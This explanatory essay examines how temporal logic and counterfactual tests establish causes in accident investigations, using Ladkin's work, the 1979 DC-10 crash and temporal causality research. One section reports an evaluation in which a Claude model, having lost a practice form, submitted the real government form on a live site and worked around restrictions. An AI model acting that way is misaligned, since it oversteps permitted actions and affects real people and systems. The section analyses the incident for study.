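Ladkin's list doesn't include the reverse of this problem. An event B that never occurs leads to everything, because the formula is vacuously true. Adding ◇B, which requires B to occur at least once, fixes this.

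### Transitivity and Hume

Ladkin's objection works only if causation is the same as causal dependence. As Ladkin explains in *Reasons and Causes*, Lewis distinguished the two. Causal dependence is counterfactual dependence between events, and it isn't transitive. Lewis defined a cause as an event connected to its effect by a chain of such dependences, which makes causation transitive. Ladkin thinks dependence is the kind of causation that matters in accident analysis, but other philosophers could reasonably disagree.

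In his example of a causal chain that fails, a runner is five kilos overweight. Running a marathon in the heat reduces the runner's weight, and losing weight normally improves health. It doesn't follow that the marathon improved the runner's health, because the runner lost the weight through dehydration.

This is a good reason to be careful with causal chains, but I don't think it shows that leads-to gives a wrong answer. The formula allows no exceptions, so "losing weight leads to better health" is false, and we can't draw conclusions from it. The everyday claim is plausible because of the word "normally", which has no equivalent in leads-to.

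Hume's objection also seems weak against the formula. Hume denied that an effect follows from its cause by logic alone, but □(B → ◇A) isn't a truth of logic. It is true of some traces and false of others, and finding out which requires observing the world. The formula resembles Hume's own first definition of a cause.

Hume's point is a bigger problem for a method of explaining accidents. Telford and Johnson wanted to derive the accident logically from earlier events. In *Some Dubious Theses in the Tense Logic of Accidents*, Ladkin (1996) replies that an analyst can always do this by adding general causal laws as premises. Logic can't justify those laws, so each one needs its own justification from physics or engineering.

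### The crew that bailed out

A better counterexample needs no unusual formulas and no disputed laws of causation. It is Ladkin's crash in which a pelican wrecks an engine and the crew bail out, which resembles an incident he recalls involving a B-1B bomber. His model makes two assumptions about bailing out:

1. Once the crew have bailed out, the aircraft stays out of control until it crashes, or forever if it never does.
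2. An aircraft that stays out of control eventually crashes.

It follows that bailing out leads to a crash. This is correct, because an aircraft that nobody is flying does come down. But the formula is true whether or not bailing out *caused* the crash. The crew caused it if they jumped out of an aircraft that they could still have landed, but not if the damaged engine had already made the crash unavoidable and they jumped to save themselves.

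Ladkin's model doesn't settle which case this was, since it treats both events as sufficient. He suggests checking which came first, because a crew that bails out after an engine failure has an obvious reason to do so. But the order isn't conclusive, because the crew might not have noticed the failure and might have jumped just to see what it was like.

The formula is weaker still if the investigator applies it only to the history of the accident. In a trace that ends with a crash, everything that happened only before the crash leads to it, including the crew's breakfast. Ladkin notes that the operators' turning up for work "leads to" the Three Mile Island accident, although no report lists it as a cause. Telford and Johnson can reply that their formulas have to hold in every run of a model, which excludes many coincidences, but then the result depends on which steps they put into the model.

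### Why Moffett and colleagues escape most of this

Telford and Johnson define causation, at least the weak kind, as leads-to. Any two events that satisfy the formula without one causing the other, such as the lamp and the buzzer, are therefore a counterexample to this definition.

Moffett and colleagues never infer causation from timing, so their causal relation, leads_to, can't be inferred from a clock advancing after every alert or a crash following a bail-out. The objection from Hume doesn't apply to them either, because they take causal relations as basic and don't define them in logical terms. Only the objection about transitivity applies directly, because they define leads_to as a chain of direct causes.

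Ladkin's main complaint in *Reasons and Causes* is that their model contains a single timeline, so it can't express what would have happened if the cause had been absent. Considering every run a system can have isn't enough for temporal logic to avoid this problem.

### Two systems with the same traces

Suppose the refund agent sometimes receives too many requests at once, which we call an overload (O). The shop might have connected the overload, the alert and the pause in two ways. In the chain, the overload triggers the alert and the alert triggers the pause. In the fork, the overload triggers both the alert and the pause, and the alert has no effect on the agent.

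| System | There is an alert at position i if | There is a pause at position i if |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | there was an overload at i − 1 | there was an alert at i − 1 |
| Fork | there was an overload at i − 1 | there was an overload at i − 2 |

Nothing else produces alerts or pauses. After one overload at position 0, the traces are:

| System | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | O | B | A | – |
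| Fork | O | B | A | – |

The chain and the fork produce the same trace whenever they receive the same overloads, however many there are. In the chain, a pause at position i requires an alert at i − 1, which requires an overload at i − 2. A pause in the chain therefore requires an overload two positions earlier, which is also the fork's rule for pauses.

Alerts cause pauses only in the chain, but no LTL formula can be true of one system and false of the other, because a formula is true or false of a trace and the two systems produce the same traces. Both satisfy "B leads to A" and the precedence rule. Both also satisfy □(B ↔ ○A), which requires a pause one step after every alert and allows no other pauses from position 1 on.

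A more powerful logic of traces wouldn't distinguish these two systems. Some researchers have used hyperproperties to formalise causality, according to *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (Baier, Funke and colleagues, 2021). A hyperproperty is a property of a whole set of traces, such as "any two runs with the same input have the same output". But these two systems have the same set of traces, so they also have the same hyperproperties. To tell them apart, the set would have to include runs in which someone interferes with the system.

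Such interference is an intervention, which overrides the rule for one variable and leaves the other rules in place. An engineer could intervene on the alert in two ways:

| What the engineer does | Chain at 0, 1, 2 | Fork at 0, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't interfere after an overload | O, B, A | O, B, A |
| Suppresses the alert after an overload | O, –, – | O, –, A |
| Triggers an alert without an overload | –, B, A | –, B, – |

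When the engineer suppresses the alert, the chain never pauses, but the fork pauses as usual. Leads-to can't distinguish the two traces, because it is vacuously true when there are no alerts, so the engineer has to check whether the pause still happens. When the engineer triggers a false alert instead, leads-to does distinguish them, because it holds in the chain and fails in the fork.

The difference would matter if the shop later connected the alarm to a detector for stolen accounts. When the detector raises an alert, the agent will pause if the system is a chain but keep paying if it is a fork, even though the old logs look the same in both cases.

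Philosophers call this problem "joint effects of a common cause". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021), it contributed significantly to the decline of theories that define causation as regular succession. In one example, adapted from Bertrand Russell, workers in London regularly go home after factory hooters sound in Manchester at five o'clock. The philosopher J. L. Mackie proposed asking, as a rough test, whether someone could have prevented the effect by preventing the supposed cause. The hooters fail this test because the London workers would still go home if the hooters were silenced.

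### Could better logs separate the two systems?

The argument holds only if every alert comes from an overload. In practice, a faulty sensor might occasionally trigger an alert when there is no overload. The chain would then pause and the fork would not, so their logs would differ and the fork would violate leads-to.

Some modern regularity theories rely on this kind of variation. A version by Graßhoff and May removes redundant conditions from a regularity until only the genuine causes remain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says this seems to solve the problem of common causes, provided that each effect has at least two alternative causes. So a log can sometimes replace an experiment, but only if the shop knows that nothing else connected the faulty alerts to the pauses. If the same power cut set off the sensor and stopped the agent, the log would make this fork look like a chain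 in which the alert caused the pause.

A more detailed log can make a causal explanation more plausible without proving it. Suppose the log also records a stop signal going from the alarm to the agent. The agent might still receive the signal, ignore it, and then pause because of the overload.

Proving that leads-to holds has a similar limit. A model checker, a program that tests whether every run of a model satisfies a formula, would report that leads-to holds in both systems. Baier and colleagues say that such results show that a system behaves in a certain way, but usually don't explain why. An engineer with an accurate model could find out why by changing the alert in the model and running it again, because the rules that generate the traces contain the information about causes.

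### When a cause does imply leads-to

Ladkin keeps a weaker link between the two ideas. He suggests that it would be plausible to adopt the axiom

(B causes A) → □(B → ◇A).

If alerts cause pauses, then alerts lead to pauses, but alerts can lead to pauses without causing them. *Some Dubious Theses* restricts the first claim to sufficient causes, and the restriction is essential.

Suppose an alert makes the agent pause only when the network is working. The alert is necessary for the pause but not sufficient. If an alert occurs on a day when the network is down, the agent doesn't pause, so leads-to is false even though alerts cause pauses on every other day. Most ordinary causes are also insufficient on their own. A short circuit can burn down a house only if there is oxygen and no sprinkler system. Mackie called such a cause an INUS condition, an insufficient but non-redundant part of an unnecessary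 but sufficient condition.

Ladkin's solution is to join the separate conditions with "and" until together they are sufficient. With N for "the network is working", this gives □((B ∧ N) → ◇A). The formula is still slightly too strong, because it checks the network only at the moment of the alert. If the network failed a moment later, before the message reached the agent, the formula would be false. A safer version is

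□((B ∧ (N W A)) → ◇A),

which promises a pause only if the network keeps working until the pause comes. If the agent also has to be responsive and the message queue has to have room, the formula needs those conditions too.

*Operational causality* uses temporal logic to characterise sufficient and necessary causes separately, each as a set of states in a model of the system. It also measures how close a sufficient cause is to being necessary.

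Another problem with Ladkin's axiom is the word "always". A claim of actual causation, such as "Tuesday's alert made the agent pause at noon", can be true even if the agent ignores every alert on Wednesday. If B stands for alerts in general, leads-to requires a pause at or after every alert, which is much stronger than the claim about Tuesday. If B stands only for Tuesday's alert, leads-to means merely that a pause came at or after it, which the investigator already knew. The axiom is therefore better suited to general requirements, such as the shop's, than to explanations of single accidents.

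TLA, the logic that Telford and Johnson used, also poses a technical difficulty. An event in TLA is a change from one state to the next, and leads-to can't connect events directly. Ladkin instead replaces each event with the condition that its precondition holds now and its postcondition holds at some point. The resulting leads-to formula can be false even when the cause is sufficient for the effect. Suppose the agent pauses whenever a reviewer switches on the alarm by hand. If the alarm comes on by itself, the precondition (alarm off) holds and then the postcondition (alarm on) holds, but the reviewer has done nothing and the agent may not pause.

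### Using a violation to refute a causal claim

Ladkin criticised Moffett and colleagues because their axioms only allow negative conclusions about causes. His own axiom has the same limitation, since a trace that satisfies leads-to doesn't establish a cause. Gerdsmeier, Ladkin and Loer (1997) therefore separate temporal from causal relations when they analyse accidents, even where one event has to follow another, and use a counterfactual test for the causal relations.

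Still, showing that a causal claim is false can be useful before an accident, when the developer may believe that the alarm works. Suppose the developer claims that, whenever the network is working, an alert is sufficient to make the agent pause within thirty seconds. If the log shows an alert followed by thirty seconds of working network and no pause, the claim is false. We can conclude this without knowing how the agent works inside.

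The claim needs its deadline because without one, no unfinished log could refute it. The developer should also state the conditions in advance, because no log can refute a claim if someone can add an exception such as "unless the server was busy" after every failure.

Alerts may still affect the agent even when a violation occurs. They may cause pauses only in combination with some condition that was missing this time, and the agent may still need an alert in order to pause. To look for such a condition, the developer could compare this alert with earlier ones after which the agent paused.

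A log without violations is much less informative about causes. If the shop has recorded a thousand overloads, each followed by an alert and a pause, both the chain and the fork would have produced that record, and another thousand such overloads would not make either one more likely.

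## What causal claims does an accident explanation make?

The chain and the fork differ in what would happen if someone suppressed an alert. An accident investigator can't go back and suppress one, and often has only one run to study. Accident reports still make claims about what would have happened in that run, for example that a payment would not have gone out if the agent had paused. This is a claim of actual causation, which concerns only that run, so other runs in which the agent behaved well without pausing are not evidence against it.

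### The closest alternatives

Ladkin and Loer's *Analysing Aviation Accidents Using WB-Analysis* explains what makes such a claim true using an account that the philosopher David Lewis published in 1973. Lewis starts from possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have gone. He assumes that any two worlds can be compared by how similar they are to the actual one, with ties allowed. The statement "if C were true, E would be true" holds if E is true in all the closest worlds where C is true. It is written C □→ E, where the box is part of the arrow and doesn't mean "always".

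C is a causal factor of E if both occurred and, without C, E would not have occurred:

C ∧ E ∧ (¬C □→ ¬E).

In *Formalism Helps in Describing Accidents*, Ladkin and Loer give the example of someone pushing an office door shut in still air. The push is a causal factor because in the closest world without it, the air is still, nobody else is nearby, and the door stays open. The door would shut without the push if all its molecules happened to move the same way at once, but that world is much less like ours.

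In the fork, where an overload triggers both the alert and the pause, the alert is not a causal factor in the pause. Lewis gets this result by keeping the past as it was for as long as possible. In the closest world without the alert, the overload still happens, the alarm fails at the last moment, and the agent pauses anyway. If we instead inferred from the missing alert that there had been no overload, there would be no pause either, and the alert would wrongly count as a cause. In the chain, removing the alert in the same way prevents the pause, so there the alert is a causal factor.

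Lewis's logic doesn't specify how to measure similarity between possible worlds, so an analyst has to argue for each judgement about which worlds are closest to the actual one. This is usually easy for doors and hydraulic lines, because engineers know how they behave.

### Why-Because Analysis

Ladkin and Loer built a method called Why-Because Analysis (WBA) around this definition. Suppose the refund agent pays a thief despite an alert. An investigator using WBA would work as follows:

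1. List the facts. The agent requested the payment, an alert went off, the message queue was full, the agent did not pause, and the payment went out. The missing pause is a "non-event", something that the procedures required and that didn't happen.
2. Fix the accident event, which here is the payment going out. In aviation, US regulations define an accident as an occurrence that causes death, serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft.
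3. Look for the immediate causal factors by asking why the payment went out. The candidates are the request, the alert and the missing pause.
4. Apply the counterfactual test to each candidate. Without the request, or with a pause, the money would have stayed put. Without the alert, it would still have gone, so the alert is not a factor.
5. Test whether the remaining factors are jointly sufficient. If the bank could have rejected the payment, they aren't, and the investigator must add that the bank accepted it.
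6. Repeat the questions for each factor, and draw a graph with an arrow from each factor to its effect. The agent didn't pause because the queue was full and the stop signal couldn't get through.

The result can depend on how the investigator words the facts. Suppose the list said "the stop signal got lost" instead of "the queue was full". Without the alert there would have been no signal to lose, so the graph would run from the alert to the lost signal, the missing pause and the payment. It would then show the alert as an indirect cause of the payment it was meant to prevent, even though the payment would still have happened without the alert.

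The sufficiency test often reveals missing facts. In a practice example by Ladkin and Loer, an aircraft stalls and hits the ground. The stall alone might explain a crash from 100 feet, but from 6,000 feet the pilot would normally have time to recover, so the list of causes also needs "recovery did not happen in time". Ladkin and Loer would include this even at 100 feet, because stating it might prompt research into faster recovery.

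To find further facts, WBA adapts John Stuart Mill's method of difference. The investigator asks how events would have gone if the fact to be explained had not occurred, compares that with what actually happened, and looks for a causal factor at the first significant divergence. This method can't guarantee a complete list of causal factors. For example, after an airliner crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, its flight recorder showed a 90-second left turn that nobody could explain until investigators found the flight management computer intact and decoded its memory.

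WBA also includes an optional formal proof that the graph is correct and sufficiently complete, though RVS, the research group behind the method, says most users see no need for it. The proofs combine Lewis's logic with temporal logic. One axiom requires causal chains to agree with the order of events, so investigators can still use a log to rule out a proposed chain.

### What the DC-10 report left out

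On 25 May 1979, as an American Airlines DC-10 was taking off from Chicago, its left engine tore away, along with the pylon that held it to the wing and some of the hydraulics. The left wing's slats, panels on the front edge that let it fly more slowly without stalling, then retracted. The wing stalled, and the aircraft rolled over and crashed.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gave the probable cause as "the asymmetrical stall and the ensuing roll of the aircraft". It attributed these to the retracted slats and the loss of two warning systems, one for stalls and one for slats in mismatched positions. Both systems were lost because the engine separated, and the engine separated because it had been damaged during maintenance. Ladkin and Loer wrote this explanation out as a causal chain and found that the chain had a gap at the stall.

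The NTSB's simulator tests had shown that the aircraft was controllable with the left slats retracted, provided it flew faster than the left wing's stall speed, which had risen to 159 knots. The retraction therefore didn't make a stall inevitable. The lost warnings couldn't explain why the stall followed, because they could affect the flight only through the pilots, and the causal chain didn't include the pilots.

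The missing fact was in the body of the report. The crew followed the airline's procedure for an engine failure, so they slowed towards a standard climb speed of 153 knots. They couldn't see the wing from the cockpit, and neither warning worked. At 159 knots, the aircraft began to roll. Ladkin and Loer therefore added that the pilots kept flying below the speed that the left wing now needed.

With this fact included, the graph looks like this:

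| Fact | Immediate causal factors |
|---|---|
| The aircraft crashed | it rolled |
| It rolled | the left wing stalled |
| The left wing stalled | the slats had retracted; the crew flew too slowly for a wing without slats |
| The crew flew too slowly | the procedure set the speed; the slat warning was out; the stall warning was out |
| The slats retracted and the warnings failed | the engine and pylon separated |
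| The engine and pylon separated | maintenance had damaged the pylon |

Ladkin and Loer's one-line version lists the slat retraction as a cause of the crew's speed. By their own test, the retraction is instead a cause of the stall, as in the table, because the crew would have flown at the same speed with the slats extended.

The omission mattered for the public debate. McDonnell Douglas, the manufacturer, published a defence of the DC-10 that closely followed the official statement and also left out the crew's speed. The company said that the duplication in the stall-warning system exceeded industry standards. Ladkin and Loer reply that if so, the standards were too low, since a flyable aircraft had crashed because it lacked a warning.

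However, the NTSB had reached the same conclusion and recommended fully redundant warning systems for aircraft in this position, so the formal analysis showed that the summary was faulty but did not reveal an unknown cause. Ladkin and Loer found similar gaps in the report on the 1993 Warsaw accident. Its list of causes omitted the position of an earth bank and the state of the runway surface, both of which the Polish authorities controlled.

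### A cause that came after the engine fell off

Johnson and Telford proposed that the original causes of an accident precede all the other relevant events. Ladkin gives the DC-10 crash as a counterexample. The crew's continuing decision to fly at the prescribed speeds was a cause of the crash, but it began after the engine had separated. Ladkin calls this decision an original cause because nothing else in the accident brought it about.

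This is consistent with the graph, in which the lost warnings helped to cause the crew's speed, because adopting a speed and keeping to it had different causes. The crew adopted the book speed because of their training and the procedure, and would have done so with every warning working. They kept to that speed as the wing approached a stall because they had no warning of the stall. Both happened after the separation, so an investigator who looked only for the first thing that went wrong would find the damaged pylon and miss the pilots' lack of information.

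### General laws or individual causes?

The philosopher Carl Hempel held that explaining an event means deducing it from particular facts and general laws. Ladkin agrees that this is a worthy goal for physics, but thinks it is too demanding for an accident report. If a bolt shears and an engine falls off, no investigator wants to derive the growing distance between the engine and the wing from Newton's laws and the equations of aerodynamics.

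An investigator could do less work by assuming a causal law for each step, such as "when the bolt shears, the engine falls off", roughly as Telford and Johnson did with leads-to. But justifying each law from physics would bring back all that work. Ladkin therefore prefers to assert individual causes directly. The investigator says that *this* engine fell off because *this* bolt sheared, then checks that the claims are consistent and explain why every important event happened.

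An explanation of the DC-10 accident can correctly claim that the slat retraction was one cause of the stall on that flight, even though slat retraction does not always lead to a stall, since the simulated aircraft stayed controllable.

Individual causal claims still rely on general knowledge. Ladkin accepts that we believe the claim about the bolt because we believe that engines generally fall off when their bolts shear, and that without such an explanation we would have reason to doubt the claim. This is a serious limitation for AI agents, because an engineer can say with confidence what a full message queue does to a stop signal, but has no comparable theory for predicting what a language model would have done if a warning had reached it.

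### Looking back with "since"

Leads-to describes the future from each position in a trace, whereas an investigator reasons backwards from the wreckage. Ladkin therefore suggests evaluating formulas in the state just after the accident and using operators for the past. The main one is "since" (S), the mirror image of "until". F S G holds at a position if G held at that position or an earlier one, and F has held at every position after G held, up to and including the current one. Just after the refund agent's payment goes out, (¬A) S B means there was an alert and the agent has not paused since.

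One advantage is that the investigator needn't describe what happens after the accident, when the aircraft may have been destroyed. Another is that if two findings both describe the state just after the accident, "and" can join them, along with the reasons for each. By contrast, if one investigator shows that the alarm was disconnected at some point in the past, and another shows that a suspicious payment went out at some point in the past, it doesn't follow that the alarm was disconnected when the payment went out.

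The past of a run is also finite, so we can reason by induction from its first step. Suppose that at each past step, the agent obeyed the rules if it had obeyed them at all earlier steps. Then it obeyed them at every past step. The reverse argument, which works backward from the last step, fails for an infinite future because there is no last step.

Ladkin presents these as formal conveniences. Like leads-to, "since" doesn't express causation, because (¬A) S B is true whether or not a pause would have stopped the payment. The causal claim has to come from the counterfactual test.

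### Does the test find too many causes?

If the operators at Three Mile Island had gone on strike the week before the accident, the plant would have shut down and the accident would not have happened. By this test, the operators' coming to work was a cause of the accident, though no report lists it as one. Ladkin raises this problem himself.

One response is to accept that a condition was a cause and say that reports select the causes worth changing. Ladkin and Loer also propose giving priority to departures from what people ought to have done. In one accident they discuss, an airliner flew into terrain at night, in rain, while part of the airport's landing guidance was out of service. All three conditions pass the counterfactual test. But the crew knew about the missing guidance before takeoff, and the approach they used was designed for darkness and bad weather, so these conditions explain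 little. Ladkin and Loer admit they can't yet say how reasoning about obligations fits with reasoning about causes.

The DC-10 accident shows the risk in this proposal. The crew followed the required procedure, so an investigator who excluded normal, correct behaviour would leave out the same fact that the official statement left out.

It may be better to state which outcomes the explanation compares. Lewis suggested explaining why one event happened *rather than* another by citing part of its history that the other would not have shared. The operators' attendance does not explain why Three Mile Island had an accident that day rather than an ordinary shift, because they also come to work on ordinary days. The crew's speed does help explain why the DC-10 crashed when the simulated aircraft stayed controllable. The investigator still has to choose the comparison, but readers can see the choice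 and dispute it.

### Two causes that were each enough

The simple test also misses some causes. In the crash where a pelican wrecked the engine and the crew bailed out, either event alone would have caused it, so neither passes the test.

Ladkin and Loer acknowledge this problem and handle it case by case. An investigator might test both events together and find that if neither had happened, there would have been no crash. This shows that at least one of them mattered, but not which. A more detailed description of the effect sometimes helps. If the refund agent's hourly pause is due just as an alert goes off, the agent would have paused anyway, but it might not have displayed "stopped by alert" on the reviewer's screen. If so, the alert is a cause of the message, which may be all the reviewer needs to know. Formal definitions of actual cause are meant to solve the problem in general, by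 testing each event while holding selected other facts fixed.

### Failures of design and control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, makes a broader objection in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). She argues that investigators who explain an accident as a chain of events can choose where the chain starts and stops, and that they often stop at a broken part or an operator's mistake. She instead treats safety as a problem of control. On her view, designers, managers and regulators are supposed to keep a system within safe limits, and an accident shows that their controls were inadequate. An accident can happen even if every component works as specified.

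For the DC-10, an investigator using this approach would ask why losing one engine could retract the slats and disable the warnings about them. The investigator would also ask how the maintenance procedure had come into use, since inspectors later found similar cracks on other DC-10s.

Ladkin's group accepts part of this. Gerdsmeier, Höhl and colleagues (1997), in *Accident Reports and Causal Explanation*, say that a complex system can fail even though nothing breaks. Ladkin and Loer also quote nuclear-industry figures in which people were responsible for 92% of errors, but operators initiated only 8% of the total. Most began in maintenance or management.

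A Why-Because graph can include such facts. An investigator could add "the warnings had no independent backup" to the DC-10 graph, and it would pass the test, because the crew would probably have flown faster if a backup had worked. But the test applies only to facts that someone has already listed, and Leveson's approach is a better guide to what to list. Some organisational failures are also hard to test. For example, "if the airline had cared more about safety" could describe many different worlds, and it is unclear which is closest to the actual one.

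### An AI model submits the wrong form

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models did things on websites that they should not have done. In one evaluation, an unreleased model had to fill in a practice copy of a government form. The copy failed to load, or the model closed it by accident, and the model then submitted the real form on the real website. According to Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue*, this happened several times. Anthropic says the incidents in its report had minimal real-world impact.

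Anthropic's account and its response to the incidents state or imply at least five causal claims:

| Causal claim | What a log of the run could show |
|---|---|
| The model submitted the real form because it had lost the practice copy | The copy became unavailable before the submission |
| Live internet access made the submission possible | The submission went out over a live connection |
| The model tends to work around obstacles when it should stop | It did so on this occasion |
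| Training encouraged this tendency | Nothing |
| New safeguards would have blocked the submission | The action that they would have had to block |

The claim about internet access is the one that an event log comes closest to supporting on its own. If the log shows that the submission used a live connection, we need to add only that a request can't reach a website without one. We know this from how networks work, not from the log.

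The counterfactual test of the claim about the practice copy depends on what the model would have done if the copy had stayed open. It would probably have filled in the copy, but the log of a failed run doesn't show this. Logs of other runs in which the copy stayed open would help, particularly if the failures to load came from a server fault unrelated to the model. The accidental closures are harder to interpret because the model closed the form itself. If it had confused the practice site with the real one, this might have caused both the closure and the submission, as the overload causes both effects in the fork.

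The missing copy and the internet connection were not jointly sufficient either, because the model could have stopped and reported the problem. As with the DC-10 chain without its pilots, the explanation also needs a fact about what the model did next. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* explains that Anthropic calls most of the behaviour in its report "persistence", meaning that the model works around a restriction when it can't finish a task as given. For a single run, this label does little more than redescribe what happened. It becomes an explanation if the same tendency predicts what the model does when other tasks fail.

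Adding the model's own account of its reasons to the log would not settle the matter. Anthropic warns that a model's explanations of its actions are not a reliable guide to its motives, according to the Russian news report *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026). The report says the company is revising its training environments so they don't reward models for getting around restrictions. To show that training encouraged the behaviour, researchers would have to train models with and without such rewards and compare them.

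Anthropic tested the claim about safeguards more directly by checking its new controls against the incidents it had described, and the controls blocked every one. This is good evidence that the controls would have stopped those particular actions, but weaker evidence that the model would not have submitted the form at all, since a model that works around obstacles might have tried another route after being blocked.

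## Can temporal logic be extended to state causes?

The counterfactual test fails when either of two causes would have been enough to produce the outcome, as when a pelican wrecks a plane's engine and the crew also bail out. The investigator must also argue by hand about which alternatives are closest to what happened. Computer scientists have worked on both problems, first by defining actual causes more carefully and then by restating the definition in terms of traces so that software can apply it.

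### Holding some facts fixed

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published the best-known definition in 2001. It starts from a causal model, which lists the variables and gives an equation for each variable inside the system. Outside factors set the remaining variables. The rules for the chain and the fork were equations of this kind. An intervention replaces one of these equations with a fixed value.

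Halpern revised the definition in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015). As Finkbeiner, Jahn and Siber (2024) restate it in *Counterfactual Explanations for MITL Violations*, a set of facts X is an actual cause of an effect E under three conditions:

1. X and E both happened.
2. If X had been different, and some other facts had stayed as they actually were, E would not have happened. The analyst may choose which other facts to hold fixed.
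3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

Suppose an alert goes off just as the refund agent's hourly save falls due. The alert stops the agent at once, so the save routine never runs. Two equations describe the situation:

- The save routine runs if a save is due and there is no alert.
- The agent pauses if there is an alert or the save routine runs.

Without the alert, the save routine would have paused the agent, so the simple counterfactual test doesn't count the alert as a cause. But the save routine didn't run. If we hold that fixed and remove the alert, the agent doesn't pause, so the alert is an actual cause. The fact that a save was due is not an actual cause, because removing it changes nothing, whatever else we hold fixed.

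The pelican example is harder. If the model contains only the rule that the aircraft crashes when the engine is wrecked or the crew have gone, it has no other fact we could hold fixed to make either event pass the test alone. Only the two events together pass, so the pair is the cause and each event is part of it. Halpern accepts this kind of result, and remarks that what people ordinarily call a cause is often only part of a cause in his sense.

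Halpern's 2015 definition is also stricter than the two before it. Any part of a cause under the 2015 definition is a cause under both earlier ones, but a cause under an earlier definition is not always part of a cause under the 2015 one. Halpern knows of no convincing argument that any definition is the right one, and thinks the best anyone can do is show that a definition is useful.

### From facts to traces

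Halpern and Pearl's definition works on a finite list of variables, and an agent that runs as a permanent service produces a trace with no last state. In 2022, Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues, in *Temporal Causality in Reactive Systems*, adapted the definition to systems that keep interacting with their surroundings. In their version, a cause is a property of the inputs to the system, such as "an alert arrives at some point", and an effect is a property of its observed behaviour. Carelli, Finkbeiner and Siber (2025), in *Closure and Complexity of Temporal Causality*, summarise the conditions:

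- The observed trace satisfies both the cause and the effect.
- The closest traces that don't satisfy the cause don't satisfy the effect either.
- No narrower property meets the other two conditions.

"Closest" has an exact meaning here, whereas Lewis left similarity to the analyst's judgement. One alternative is at least as close to the observed trace as another if every input change it makes also appears in the other. Removing one alert is therefore closer than removing that alert and adding another. Removing only Monday's alert and removing only Tuesday's are not comparable, since neither set of changes contains the other.

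Carelli and colleagues give a small example that applies to the refund agent. Suppose a separate program sends the agent alerts, and the agent stops permanently once two alerts arrive less than three steps apart. In the observed run, alerts arrive at positions 0 and 1, and the agent stops. What caused it to stop?

| Change to the inputs | Alerts at positions | Does the agent stop? |
|---|---|---|
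| None | 0, 1 | yes |
| Remove the first alert | 1 | no |
| Remove the second alert | 0 | no |
| Remove the second alert, add alerts from position 2 on | 0, 2, 3, 4 … | yes |

The cause is B ∧ ○B, "an alert at position 0 and another at position 1". Removing either alert prevents the stop. In the last row the agent stops even though the cause is absent, but this doesn't refute the claim, because the run with only the second alert removed is closer to what happened. The narrower property "alerts at 0 and 1 and none at 2" would fail the second condition, because a run with an extra alert at position 2 lacks that property, but the agent still stops in it, and no closer run avoids the stop.

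If alerts instead arrive at every step forever, no particular pair is responsible, because removing it leaves other pairs. The cause is then ◇(B ∧ ○(B ∨ ○B)), which means "at some point, two alerts occur less than three steps apart". Allowing temporal formulas as causes helps here, because a list of individual events couldn't express this.

### Computing the cause

In these examples, someone had to guess the cause and then check it. *Checking and Sketching Causes on Temporal Sequences* (Beutner, Finkbeiner and colleagues) automated the check with a tool called CATS, which can also search for causes by trying candidates one after another. *Synthesis of Temporal Causality* (Finkbeiner, Frenkel and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first general method for computing a cause directly.

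Their method uses a simpler description of a cause. Changing more and more inputs gives traces further and further from the observed one. A trace belongs to the cause if it has the effect and every closer trace does too. In the table, the last trace has the effect but doesn't belong to the cause, because the closer trace with a single alert lacks the effect. In mathematical terms, the cause is the largest downward-closed set of traces that satisfy the effect, meaning that if a trace is in the set, so is every closer trace.

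This agrees with the three conditions. The second implies that for every trace outside the cause, some trace at least as close lacks the effect, so any trace for which no such trace exists must be inside the cause. The third excludes all other traces. A given system, trace and effect therefore have at most one cause.

Finkbeiner and colleagues illustrate the method with a system that has inputs x and y and an output e, where the cause of the effect is ◇x, "x occurs at some point". They say the effect persists under any change to the inputs that keeps at least one x. Deleting every x while leaving y unchanged removes the effect.

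They also tried it on arbiters, components that grant access to a shared resource. For an arbiter that grants access only when someone asks, the cause of a grant is the request. For a "spurious" arbiter, which also issues grants that nobody requested, the cause is "true", the property that every trace has, because no change to the requests would have prevented the grant. The formula "a request leads to a grant" is true of an arbiter that keeps issuing grants whatever happens, just as "an alert leads to a pause" is true of an agent that pauses every hour. Temporal causality distinguishes such an arbiter from one that grants access only on request.

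### When no trace is closest

Suppose the refund agent receives an alert at every step forever, and someone asks what would have happened if the alerts had eventually stopped. A run in which they stop after two days is closer to the actual run than one in which they stop after one day, and a run in which they stop later is always closer still. There is therefore no closest run, so a definition that refers to "the closest traces" doesn't pick out any traces.

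Lewis anticipated such chains and refused to assume that a closest world always exists. Coenen and colleagues assumed that one does, and changed their measure of closeness to guarantee it. Finkbeiner and Siber (2023) explain in *Counterfactuals Modulo Temporal Logics* that this change makes the measure very coarse. In the example above, every run in which the alerts eventually stop would count as equally close to the actual one, whether they stop on the first day or in the tenth year.

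The later papers keep the finer measure and drop the assumption. For each trace without the cause, they require a trace at least as close that lacks the effect. With alerts at every step, this requirement is met if we can always find a trace without the effect further along the chain, even though the chain never ends.

### What kind of property can a cause be?

Carelli and colleagues sorted effects into classes to study whether an investigator will see the cause of a failure in a finite log. If an effect is a safety, guarantee or recurrence property, its cause belongs to the same class. A guarantee property, such as "a payment goes out", can be established from some finite beginning of a trace. A recurrence property requires something to happen infinitely often.

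If the shop's rule sets a deadline (bounded leads-to), it is a safety property. Missing the deadline is then a guarantee property, and so is its cause, which means a finite part of the input record is enough to show that the cause was present. If the rule sets no deadline (plain leads-to), it is violated when, from some point on, an alert is always waiting. This violation is a persistence property, meaning that something eventually holds permanently, and Carelli and colleagues show that the cause of a persistence property may not be a persistence property itself.

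Their counterexample is easier to follow with a light that is on at every step. The effect is "the light is always on, or at some point it comes back on after being off", and the cause is "the light is on infinitely often". If the light went off for good, a run closer to the actual one would have it on continuously until then and off ever after, and that run lacks the effect. The two halves of the effect are a simple safety property and a simple guarantee property, but no finite record could confirm or refute the cause.

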